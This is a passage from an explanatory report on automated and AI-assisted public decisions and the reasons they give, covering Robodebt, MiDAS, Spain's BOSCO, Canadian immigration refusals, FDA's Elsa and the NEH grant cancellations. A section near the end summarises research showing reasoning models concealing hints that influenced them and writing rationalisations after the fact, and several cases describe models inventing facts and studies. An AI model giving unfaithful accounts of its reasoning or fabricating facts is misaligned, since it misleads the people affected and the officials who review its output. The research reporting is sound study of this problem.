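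The agency had also claimed that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled out this blanket exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, which the same court interpreted broadly in its earlier SCHUFA judgment. It entitles a person to learn how the system produced its result so that she can contest it, but it does not replace the public-law duty to justify a rejection. A public authority needs a lawful ground to reject someone, whereas a phone company may turn away a customer on a weak hunch, within the limits of discrimination law. An authority that only followed the ruling could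 send Keller the list of factors, but it would still have to tell her which legal rule justified the rejection.

Comparisons with different data can also mislead, because an authority can usually choose among several. Keller's score might have fallen below 30% if she had owned a pharmacy before or picked a town with a hospital. The authority could truthfully tell her this without mentioning the withdrawn licence.

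### A red flag in Spain

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity. According to FSFE (2026), a group that campaigns for free software, the government created the discount in 2009 for an estimated five million households. After a 2016 court ruling led to stricter rules, all recipients had to register again by the end of 2018. A program called BOSCO checked whether they still qualified.

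The electricity supplier enters the household's details, and BOSCO returns, in effect, a green or red flag that the supplier has to follow. The program gives a reason only when it can't complete the check. Otherwise, a rejected household learns only that it does not meet the requirements, not which one it failed. It can complain to the consumer services, but it may not know what to contest.

Civio, a non-profit organisation that monitors public institutions, said the program was denying the discount to widows who should have received it and demanding a form of consent from large families that the regulations did not require. In 2018 Civio asked for the source code. Spain's transparency council granted it the technical specification and test results but not the code. Two courts agreed, accepting that attackers could use the code to reach sensitive data about tax, disability and domestic violence.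 The state also relied on its copyright, an argument that Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) dismisses as an excuse.

In *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) ordered the state to give Civio the code for BOSCO. The judges held that the duty to give reasons also covers automated administrative acts, and that the reasons for BOSCO's decisions lie in the parameters written into its code. The ministry's general description of the program was not enough to show whether those parameters matched the regulations. The judges gave the copyright little weight because the state had written the program for a public purpose, outside the market. They found the security risks poorly specified, and noted that access to code can also help people strengthen a system. They were also concerned that a mistake in an automatic program repeats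 in every similar case.

The CJEU ruled that a formula was not enough for CK, while the Spanish judges ruled that Civio needed the code as well as a description. Both rulings can be right, because a rejected widow needs to know which condition she failed, whereas Civio has to read the code to check whether the program's conditions match those in the regulations.

The widow gained less from the ruling than Civio did because it was a freedom-of-information case. The judges did not annul any rejection or order the ministry to give reasons for a red flag. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026), an article in the law journal *Eunomía*, argues that public algorithms settle decisions in advance, as regulations do, and should meet the same standards of transparency. The Tribunal Supremo classified BOSCO as a tool for checking whether people meet a regulation, not as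 a regulation itself. On that view, the regulation should prevail wherever the code departs from it, but a household can insist on this only if it knows about the discrepancy.

### Robodebt: from an average to a debt

Authorities can also use a calculation to take back money they have already paid. Australians on unemployment benefit reported their income every fortnight, and that fortnight's payment depended on it. Under a scheme now known as Robodebt, which the government piloted in 2015 and expanded in 2016, software compared those reports with annual income from the tax office. It divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight.

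Suppose a man earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses his job, and correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights he spends on benefits. His income for the year is A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. The software therefore counts A$500 of undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits, or A$6,500 in total. The department asked people like him to explain the difference, often with payslips from years before. If they didn't, the department used the average to calculate a debt and demanded repayment.

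In 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the Australian government conceded that the averaged figures could not support the conclusion that she owed anything. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in a later case in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million, which it refunded. It also cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

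Robodebt's calculation was easy to explain, but even a full explanation would not have been a reason to demand money. The law based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight, and an annual average is not evidence of fortnightly earnings unless the person's income was steady. Some of the 433,000 people had probably been overpaid, but the department had not established which of them or by how much.

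### MiDAS: from a mismatch to fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. It compared what claimants had reported with employers' records, and in some cases spread a worker's wages evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt did over a year. When the figures differed, the agency sent claimants a questionnaire in which it asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Many had stopped claiming by then and no longer checked the online accounts where the questionnaires arrived. If they did not answer within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds to collect the money.

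A mismatch shows that two records differ. Fraud requires intent to deceive, and neither the mismatch nor the claimant's failure to answer a questionnaire establishes that intent. She may have misunderstood the form, or her employer may have entered the wrong week.

The Contrarian reports that MiDAS accused tens of thousands of people, that an audit found 93% of its flags wrong, and that the state paid $20 million. The 93% comes from a state review of about 22,000 findings made without human involvement. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that a larger review found 85% of about 40,000 fully automated findings wrong, along with 44% of about 22,600 findings in which an employee had played some part. The employees may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how many errors they caught. Still, 44% is far too high an error rate for fraud accusations that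 involved an official.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later refunded money it had wrongly taken. In 2022, the state agreed to pay the $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people whose property the agency had seized.

### Where software can supply the reason

Human reasons may not deserve so much respect either. An official can dislike an application, decide to reject it, and only then look for a regulation that fits. People also give sincere explanations that can't be true. In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers secretly handed over the other photograph and asked the volunteers why they had chosen it. Most volunteers didn't notice the switch and explained their preference for a face they had not chosen.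 Officials can also give false reasons deliberately. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court sent back a decision to add a citizenship question to the census because the government's stated reason appeared to be contrived.

Written reasons are therefore poor evidence of how an official made up his mind, and it would be unfair to condemn software for failing a test that people fail too. But written reasons still have most of their value. Once the authority states that a regulator withdrew Keller's licence, she can prove that no regulator did, whatever the official was thinking. Reasons written afterwards are less useful as a check on the official, since writing them will rarely make him change a decision he has already made.

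The objection is strongest where software applies a fixed legal rule. Suppose a regulation requires every pharmacy to name a registered pharmacist, and an applicant leaves the field blank. A program can generate the reply, "The regulation requires a registered pharmacist, and your form does not name one, so we cannot grant the licence." This reply gives the fact, the rule and the link between them. An official who rewrote it would add nothing to the reason, but might notice that the applicant had put the name in the wrong box.

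BOSCO could have produced reasons of this kind. It checked conditions set by regulation, so its output could have shown a household that its income was above the limit, and by how much. The Tribunal Supremo accepted that there were grounds for withholding such details from the supplier, which did not need them, but the ministry had given the household no other way to learn them. The defect was in the design of the notice, and an official would not have fixed it by copying the red flag into a letter.

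A reason can look complete and still be wrong if the program encodes the rule incorrectly. Robodebt also applied a fixed rule, but not the one in the legislation. An authority that wants software to supply reasons would have to test the code against the law and let the applicant see the facts the software used.

An algorithm's output is also an incomplete reason for a rejection when an official can waive the rule behind it. CivCheck correctly flagged that Seattle's basement project was missing a land survey, and the city had a rule about surveys, but an official had the power to waive it. A complete reason for rejecting the project would also have to explain why the official did not use that power. Jenner & Block note that a public body that relies too heavily on an algorithm may have "fettered" its discretion, meaning that it has unlawfully restricted its own freedom to decide.

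The term "good conduct" in Keller's regulation leaves a similar choice open. Somebody has to decide whether a manager shares the blame for a withdrawn licence, and whether an unpaid fee is as serious as selling stolen medicines. The authority's managers could avoid these decisions by programming the software to treat every withdrawal as a failure of conduct. Each applicant would then receive a clear and complete reason, but it would be based on a rule that the legislature never made.

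A prediction is not an adequate reason for a rejection, even when the model works well. A visa officer also makes a prediction when deciding whether a visitor will go home, but if the officer writes that the applicant has no job and overstayed in 2019, he can dispute both facts and argue with the judgement. A score of 34% means that 34% of people with similar files commit a breach. Keller can correct the entries that put her in that group, but once they are accurate, she cannot prove that she is among the 66% who do not.

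A legislature could change this by making a score above 30% a legal ground for rejection. The score would then formally be a complete reason, because the authority would only have to show that it was correct. Aziz Huq, who prefers a well-calibrated machine decision to a right to a human one, might accept such a law if the model made fewer mistakes than officials do. Whether Keller should accept it depends on whether the state owes her a judgement about her own conduct or only good odds of a correct decision. Under the regulation that governs her application, the 34% score is a reason to call the regulator and ask what happened to the old licence.

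## What goes wrong when the system also writes the reasons?

A language model can easily write the kind of reasoned letter that would have served Ruth Keller best. An official gives the model her file and Regulation 8 and asks for a letter refusing the licence. A minute later he has one that cites the right regulation and connects it to a fact about her, though nobody had to read the file and conclude from it that she should not have a pharmacy. If he had asked for a letter granting the licence, the model would have written an equally competent one.

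Letters like this pass review partly because good writing used to be evidence of work. When officials wrote their own reasons, it was hard to write a specific and orderly letter without spending time with the file. A model produces specific and orderly text whether or not the content is right. Checking a draft also takes much longer than reading it. If a draft makes twelve factual claims and each takes two minutes to trace to a document, checking them takes 24 minutes, while reading the draft takes one. An authority that bought the software to save time is unlikely to have set aside enough time for these checks.

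Machine-written reasons can contain an invented fact, such as a fine that Keller never received. They can also use standard wording that ignores the evidence. "You have not provided sufficient evidence of good conduct" could be sent to any applicant, including one who provided that evidence in attachment 14. Or they can argue plausibly for an outcome that was decided on other grounds. Suppose Keller's score alone led to the rejection, and the model then found a late annual return to cite as the reason. The late return is real and arguably relevant to good conduct, but it played no part in the decision.

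A reviewer can catch an invented fact by comparing the letter with the file, and ignored evidence by looking in the file for anything the letter omits. Neither check exposes an argument composed after the fact, because every sentence in it may be true. To detect such an argument, the reviewer would need to look at other cases. If forty applicants with late returns got their licences, the late return is not why the authority refused Keller a licence.

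### Kémy Adé's job

Kémy Adé is a health scientist from France with a Sorbonne doctorate in the immunology of ageing. She was a postdoctoral research fellow and guest teacher at McMaster University in Canada and had applied for permanent residence. In late February 2026, the immigration department, IRCC, rejected her application on the grounds that her job duties did not match the work experience she claimed. The rejection letter listed her duties as wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting. *When AI gets it wrong*, a lawyer's newspaper column (Powell, 2026), notes that Adé had never done any of this work or described it in her application.

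The Toronto Star broke the story in March. The letter ended with a disclaimer, believed to be the department's first explicit mention of generative AI in an immigration refusal. Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties* quotes the Star's account of the disclaimer, which stated that generative AI had supported the processing of the application, that an officer had verified all the generated content, and that the department had not used generative AI to make or recommend a decision.

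Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, said he could not comprehend how any human being had made this decision and would love to see what the officer saw (Peoples Gazette, *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application*, 2026). The article calls Adé Nigerian in its headline but a scientist from France in its text. IRCC replied that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role. It reopened the file after Vukelic asked for reconsideration, but the published accounts do not give a final outcome.

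Every statement in the disclaimer could be true. An officer who believes that an applicant builds robot panels will reject her claim to have worked as a scientist, and he would be right to do so if those were her duties. Once the software had supplied the false duties, it did not need to recommend a rejection. The officer may also have verified the generated content only against other generated content. If he compared the draft letter with a machine-written summary, the duties would have matched.

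Vukelic concluded that the software had hallucinated the duties, producing plausible but false text. The disclaimer makes this likely, but the duties sound like a real job, so they might instead have come from another applicant's file. In that case, a second person's application might also contain errors. Only IRCC can find out, because no one else has what the officer saw.

The department's documents show how this could happen under a policy that seems to forbid it. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister dated 12 February, states that the department does not allow generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications". The same note lists generative AI "for creating summaries" among current uses, and announces a new internal chatbot that helps employees with writing, editing, summarising and analysis. Both statements can be true only if summarising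 an application is not part of deciding it. IRCC takes that view in its AI strategy, which puts "creating summaries" and "producing documents" in the same low-risk category as triage. Bellissimo (2026), an immigration lawyer, argues that summaries and refusal templates do far more than assist, because they structure what an officer sees. Adé's case supports his argument, since a wrong description of her job was enough to decide it.

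The government's public explanations have not cleared this up. In the Senate of Canada's *Question Period* (2026) on 14 April, a senator asked what would stop such mistakes from harming qualified applicants. Pierre Moreau, the government's representative, answered that AI sorts the files but makes no decisions. When the senator asked whether hallucinations could corrupt the sorting, Moreau said that AI was not triaging people.

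IRCC now tells applicants more than it told Adé. According to its page *Explaining application refusals* (2025, since updated), it has sent officers' decision notes with most temporary residence refusals since July 2025 and most permanent residence refusals since 26 May 2026. Someone in Adé's position would have more text in which to spot an invented job. But the notes explain the officer's conclusion and need not include the summary the officer relied on.

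### Elsa and the missing studies

Adé knew immediately that the letter described somebody else's work, but an invented study is harder to recognise because no reviewer knows every paper in a field.

The US Food and Drug Administration launched its AI assistant, Elsa, in June 2025 and said staff could use it to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels, speed up the review of clinical trial plans and choose sites to inspect. The next month, CNN reported that current and former employees had found Elsa inventing studies and misrepresenting real research. One of them said that anything staff lacked time to double-check was unreliable. Others found it useful for meeting notes and summaries. Some said it could not open many of the documents that companies submit, which limited its use in reviewing products.

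Jeremy Walsh, the agency's head of AI, acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate like other language models, and the commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said that staff did not have to use it. The agency says its experts verify Elsa's work. This is a reasonable safeguard if they have the time, but the employee who complained to CNN described what happens when they don't. These accounts come from Elsa's first two months and include no error rate.

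No public report has traced the rejection of a product to Elsa. This is somewhat reassuring, because a drug company has scientists who would look up a study that the agency used against its product, and with millions of dollars at stake, it would have a strong motive to complain if the study did not exist. Adé had only a lawyer and her knowledge of her own job. But a drug company would have no such motive if an invented study made its drug look safer, so a wrong approval based on one could stay hidden for much longer than a wrong rejection.

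### A quotation from no known judgment

False authorities in official reasons do not always come from AI. Dezso Horvath, a former Hungarian police officer, received refugee protection in Canada in 2016. Canadian officials later learned that Hungary had issued a warrant for his arrest on charges of harassing a former partner. He said the police had invented the charges in retaliation. In December 2024, the Refugee Protection Division of the Immigration and Refugee Board cancelled his refugee status on the ground that he had concealed a serious crime.

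The central question was whether harassment counted as "serious." The board member answered it with a quotation he attributed to the Federal Court: "Canadian Courts have consistently held that criminal harassment is a serious non-political crime." He gave no case name, and the Court has never said this in a ruling. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*, reports that Justice Angus Grant called the source a "phantom" decision in his ruling of 3 November 2026 and sent the case back to the board. Grant would have overlooked a missing reference to a real case, or an accurate paraphrase without a reference, but this quotation appeared to settle the question the board member had to decide.

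The judge did not establish that anyone had used AI, and neither side raised the question in court. Horvath's own lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, doubts that AI was involved. He told Mach that the board had received a lot of case law from the government, had probably misunderstood it, and had been careless. The board says it directs members not to use AI tools when they decide cases or write decisions. But it is developing tools to help them write clearer, more concise rulings, according to Western Standard's *Canada’s immigration system grapples with rise in AI-generated asylum claims*.

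At the hearing, the minister's lawyer admitted that he had also noticed the false quotation, but called it a typo. Grant did not accept this. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence fantôme à la SPR* (2026) reports that Grant said he did not know how the quotation had arisen or what part it had played in the board member's thinking, and that the quotation therefore made the decision unreasonable. He also found other errors, including a failure to consider Horvath's actual sentence of 180 hours of community service.

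A federal court in Mississippi offered a similar excuse, although it acknowledged that a law clerk had used generative AI. Its order temporarily blocking a state law that restricted teaching about diversity had cited a nonexistent appeal decision, misquoted the law and attributed statements to fictitious people. The court called the errors "clerical" and maintained that they had not affected its core reasoning. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the appeals court rejected this excuse in October 2026, threw out a later injunction in the case and reassigned the case to another judge.

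Both excuses assume that the real reasoning happened elsewhere and that someone can remove the false parts without affecting it. That may be true, but the person who lost the case has only the written reasons to go on. Courts also publish inaccurate citations. An audit found dozens in decisions of Canada's Federal Court, and the court's chief justice promised a review, according to Mach (2026), in *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*.

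### Chinook's standard sentences

Reasons can also ignore the evidence when no AI is involved. Many Canadian visa officers use Chinook, a program based on Microsoft Excel that takes information from IRCC's main case system and lays it out in a spreadsheet, so that officers can review it faster than by opening each file. It also offers standard refusal sentences that officers can select and edit. IRCC says that Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. Karas and Asadi (2026) describe it as a support tool rather than an automated decision-maker in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*.

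Even so, an officer working from a spreadsheet may not see the document that answers his doubt, and he can state the doubt in a standard sentence without looking for an answer. In *Khosravi* (2023), a woman had explained in some detail how her studies in Canada would fit into a change of career, and the officer's reasons did not meaningfully address her explanation. Justice Sébastien Grammond of the Federal Court noted that the officer had used Chinook. He warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool shows the officer only part of the application, but he did not find that Chinook had caused the error in this case.

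In *Safarian*, also from 2023, Grammond accepted that standard wording is not improper in itself. This seems right, since an officer who refuses 500 applicants because they failed to show that they can pay for their stay need not word each refusal differently. Grammond still set aside the refusal in *Safarian* because its reasons were illogical.

Applicants have had little success in blaming the tool. The Federal Court looks at the reasons, and it held in *Haghshenas* (2023) that the use of AI does not by itself make a decision unreasonable. In *Raja* (2023), an applicant argued that Chinook had made the officer's assessment unfair, and lost because he had no evidence that it had caused the officer to overlook anything. Such evidence may no longer exist if the material the tool generated has been deleted. In *Mehrara* (2024), the court cautioned that systematically deleting such material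 may not be best practice, particularly where there are risk indicators.

Some immigration lawyers believe that these tools have made decisions worse and driven people to court. Nalini Reddy, a lawyer in Winnipeg, told Global News that an officer refused her client a visitor visa because the client's family ties in Canada suggested that she would overstay. The client's partner was Canadian, but her children, other relatives and friends were all in the Philippines. Another lawyer, Andrew Koltun, won a court case for an Afghan refugee whose evidence an officer had not fully considered. The new decision repeated the old reasons, with the same error, and the case had to go back to court.

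The court's immigration caseload has more than quadrupled since 2020. The department denies that technology explains the increase and points to the volume of applications and decisions. Jacqueline Bonisteel, one of its critics, agrees that higher demand and tighter limits could explain part of the increase. Paul Crampton, the court's former chief justice, also linked it to the number of people trying to come to Canada.

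The timing does not clearly support either side. IRCC began using automated triage for visitor visas from China and India in 2018, yet court cases in 2020 were in line with the previous decade. They jumped to 9,700 in 2021, before the department extended this triage to all other countries in January 2022. That makes it hard to blame triage alone, but the pandemic also distorted the figures for 2020 and 2021. The first quarter of 2026 brought just over 6,600 cases, a slightly slower pace than in 2025. A more useful analysis would compare the share of refusals people challenged, and how often they won, before and after officers began using each tool.

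The court has only 44 judges, and immigration now makes up 86% of the cases it hears. Koltun says his Afghan client's first case took a year to reach a hearing, and the second still has no hearing date after a year and a half. Any time the standard sentences saved the officer in that case is probably much less than the court and the client have lost.

### Arguments written after the outcome

The remaining fault is harder to document in a real case because outsiders rarely know what produced a decision. In an experiment, researchers can introduce the cause and check whether it appears in the explanation.

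In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models that write out their reasoning before answering disclose what influenced their answers. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so an accurate account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In many of the other cases, the model argued for the hinted answer as though it had worked it out from the question. Explanations that left out the hint were also longer on average, so a reviewer who trusted the explanation that looked more thorough would often have trusted the wrong one.

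Other researchers at Anthropic traced the computations inside a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the size of the answer along one path and worked out its last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. In another test, they gave it a calculation it could not do and a suggested answer. It worked backwards from that answer and wrote down an intermediate figure that would lead to it.

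The models in these experiments are old, and some tests have had more encouraging results. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), asked models paired questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Some models answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. Such rationalisation occurred in 13% of cases for GPT-4o mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Harry Mayne and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict the model's answer to a slightly altered case. Across 18 models, including much newer ones, the explanations helped, but 5% to 15% of them were seriously misleading. If the same rates applied to an authority that issues 10,000 machine-explained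 rejections a year, 500 to 1,500 people would receive a seriously misleading explanation.

In all these experiments, a model explains its own output. Keller's authority would use a statistical model to score her and a separate language model to write the letter. The language model has no record of how the statistical model reached 34%, so its letter could match the real cause only by luck or if someone had given it a list of the influential factors.

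An official who drafts his own letter may also start from the outcome, but he can get stuck when the file doesn't support it. A model that has to produce a refusal will usually generate some other reason for it. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) reports that Quebec's courts adopted a rule in 2026 allowing judges to use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not to analyse the facts or draft the reasons.

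A letter that cites the wrong cause also wastes the applicant's reply. Suppose the authority cites the late annual return, and Keller proves that it arrived on time. She has answered the only reason she received, but her score is still 34% because the return never affected it. The software still recommends a rejection, and the language model can write a new letter within a minute, perhaps about her lack of experience as an owner.

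## Who answers for the rejection?

Suppose Ruth Keller proves that no regulator ever withdrew her old licence, and asks who made the mistake. The reviewer says he relied on the electronic form. The superior who signed the letter relied on the reviewer. The managers who set the 30% threshold never saw her file, and the company that sold the software points to a contract under which officials make all the decisions. All these answers may be true, but nobody takes responsibility for the wrong rejection.

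Part of the difficulty is that people use "responsible" for at least four different things.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | In Keller's case |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal authority** | Holding the power to reject, under a statute or a delegation | The superior who signs |
| **The individual decision** | Weighing the file and explaining the outcome | The reviewer, and the superior if she considers the file herself |
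| **The system** | Choosing, testing and correcting the software, or switching it off | The managers who bought it and set the threshold |
| **Liability** | Paying compensation or facing a penalty | Usually the authority as a whole |

These can come apart completely. In a dispute over American humanities grants, one man had the legal authority and two others made the decisions.

### Fourteen hundred cancelled grants

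The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that pays for research, books, archives and museum projects. Congress gave its chairperson the power to award grants, but the chairperson normally has to wait for an advisory council's recommendation. In April 2025, more than 1,400 grant holders received notices cancelling their awards. Four weeks before her grant was due to start, Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, lost $60,000 for a book about a temple theft. She says the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job.

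The grant holders sued in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and in May 2026 the federal judge Colleen McMahon described how the cancellations had happened. President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff had rated existing grants by how closely they related to DEI. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh then arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before.

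Fox took grants that the staff had marked as unrelated to DEI and pasted their short descriptions into ChatGPT. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", and requested a yes or no with an explanation, in under 120 characters total. He did not define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications. McMahon thought it would not be surprising if ChatGPT had picked up from the repeated requests which answer Fox wanted.

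ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, with an explanation that summarised the project and added "#DEI". It also answered yes for a plan to digitise old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, because this would share "valuable cultural heritage". For a documentary about the Colfax massacre of 1873, in which a white mob killed dozens of Black men in Louisiana, its explanation was that the event had affected Black civil rights.

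Fox put these answers into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the rationales, but he could see that some made no sense. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant whose rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded, "it's your decision".

Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. The day before, Fox had told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top" and asked him to let them know if he no longer wanted to stay on their side. Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had not pressured them and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

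DOGE staff drafted the notices, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency. One version cited the President's agenda, did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, and told recipients to contact McDonald with urgent questions. McDonald had not chosen the grants for cancellation, and under oath he could not explain why some were cancelled and others were not. He still maintained that he "was the final decider". McMahon found the emails more convincing and called his signature a "fig leaf".

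### Blaming the tool

The government's lawyers suggested that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon refused to treat ChatGPT and the government as separate actors. DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and chosen the criterion. The government could not point to any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. She compared the government's argument to lawyers filing briefs that cite invented cases and then blaming the AI.

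None of her three constitutional and statutory holdings depends on AI, and she could have reached the same results if Fox had paid a student to write the rationales. She found that DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants. She also found that cancelling them for their perceived viewpoint, or for their association with the Biden administration, violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and that selecting them by race, religion, sex and similar traits violated the guarantee of equal protection. She did not rule on the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the case does not settle whether a rationale from ChatGPT could ever be an adequate reason to cancel a grant.

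An authority that tells a tool what to look for and adopts its answers is responsible for those answers. Ascher (2026) draws the same lesson in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* and adds that agencies should use language models only where accountable officials can meaningfully review the work. But he overstates ChatGPT's part in the case by treating its outputs as the basis for more than 1,400 cancellations. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE cancelled as related to DEI, and DOGE used lists that combined ChatGPT's answers with the NEH staff's own ratings.

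The government's motive was unusually easy to prove because Fox had typed it into the prompt. If Keller's authority bought a scoring model that marked down pharmacists with foreign degrees, although nobody had asked for that, the authority would still be responsible for the rejections. But an American court would generally require proof that officials meant to discriminate, and there would be no prompt to prove it. Ascher describes direct evidence like Fox's prompt as extremely rare.

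It also took a lawsuit to discover who had made the decisions. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which showed DOGE's role or the use of ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered it to search properly, it produced about 3,700 more. Some evidence may never turn up. McDonald testified that he had set his messages on the Signal app to auto-delete within days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

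The Authors Guild (2026), one of the plaintiffs, reports that McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the notices for the whole class of about 1,400 grant holders, but did not order it to pay them immediately. Kadetsky may need a separate case in another court to get her money. The plaintiffs sued Fox and Cavanaugh in their official capacities, so neither man owes anything personally under the ruling. The government has appealed, so a higher court could still reverse the ruling. The scholarly associations are separately appealing over closed NEH offices and programmes, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*.

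A drug manufacturer offered a similar excuse to the US Food and Drug Administration. The company had used an AI tool to write product specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. Inspectors found gaps in its process validation, the evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces the intended drug. The company's representatives reportedly said they had not known about the requirement because the AI had not flagged it (Mondaq, 2026). The agency sent a warning letter in April 2026, which sets out allegations that have not been tested in court. Still, it would be awkward for the agency to blame its own AI assistant, Elsa, when defending a rejection.

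### Signing without deciding

Long before computers, American courts heard complaints that officials had signed decisions they had not considered themselves. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), firms that sold livestock on commission at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the maximum rates that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for them. The statute entitled them to a full hearing. They alleged that the Secretary had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence or considering their arguments, and had relied on what his staff told him. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," and the Supreme Court held that, if the allegations were true, the firms had not had their hearing.

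He accepted that the Secretary could have an examiner take the evidence and competent subordinates sift and analyse it, as long as the person who decided then considered it. This fits how the NEH normally worked. Its chairs accepted the advisory council's recommendation more than 90% of the time, because expert panels had already judged the proposals. A chair who trusted those experts could still be making a real decision. In DOGE's process, neither ChatGPT nor the two men using it had looked beyond the short descriptions, so McDonald had no comparable judgement to rely on.

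*Morgan* is of limited use to someone like Keller, though. It concerned a statute that promised a full hearing, which many applicants for visas and licences do not get. It is also hard to prove that an official did not consider the evidence, and Keller has only a letter with a name on it. When the stockyards case returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the justices said that the Secretary should never have had to testify about how he reached his decision. Courts have rarely allowed such questions since, unless there were strong signs of bad faith. The humanities scholars got their answers because the government's first set of documents was so plainly incomplete.

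An Australian case raised the more basic question of whether an official letter contains a decision if nobody thought about its contents. In 2014 the tax office wrote to a man named Pintarich, who owed tax and interest, and agreed to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000. The letter described this figure as including interest. He paid it, but the office later told him he still owed interest. To produce the letter, an official had entered some details into a template for bulk letters and had not intended to waive anything.

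In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Federal Court ruled two to one for the tax office. The majority held that a decision normally requires somebody to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached, so the office had never decided to waive the interest. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that authorities increasingly issue decisions with little or no human thought, and that the law has to adapt if people are to rely on what they receive.

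If a court applied the majority's reasoning to Keller, she could argue that the authority had never decided her application because nobody had formed a view on it. That would help her if she wanted a fresh decision, but it could hurt her if the tribunal hears only appeals against decisions. The ruling also perversely let an authority avoid being bound by a letter it regretted by showing that its own official had not thought about it. Some Australian statutes, including the Migration Act for some visa decisions, avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as the decision of a minister or official. Such a provision identifies who has the legal authority, but a minister who has never heard of an applicant can't tell her why she was rejected.

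### What an official needs before blame is fair

The superior signed forty letters in four hours that afternoon, including Keller's rejection. She had an average of six minutes for each, a quarter of the time a proper check might take. She may have caught some errors, but it would be unreasonable to expect her to catch them all, whatever the manual says about her duties.

Besides time, she needs the file itself, including attachment 14, and not only a machine-written summary. She has to know enough about pharmacy regulation to judge what "good conduct" means, and enough about the model to know what the 34% leaves out. Her power to override the software has to exist in practice as well as in the manual, and she needs protection when she uses it. If she approves an applicant against the software's advice and a patient comes to harm, people will ask why she ignored the warning. If she follows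 the advice and it is wrong, she can say that everyone follows it. Unless her managers defend reasonable overrides that turn out badly, agreeing with the software will usually be safer for her career.

McDonald lacked most of these things. He had one-line rationales of unknown origin, and two men had made it clear that they would go ahead without him. McMahon called him powerless, which was true in practice, but McDonald had the legal authority that DOGE lacked and could have refused to let them use his name. It is fair to blame him for lending his signature, but not for choosing to cancel the Boston Pops grant.

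The same reasoning applies to less dramatic cases. An official who had the file and enough time to read it but never opened it has no excuse. An official who had only six minutes should answer for signing without telling anyone that this was too short. Whoever set the quota should answer for the errors that no one could have found in that time.

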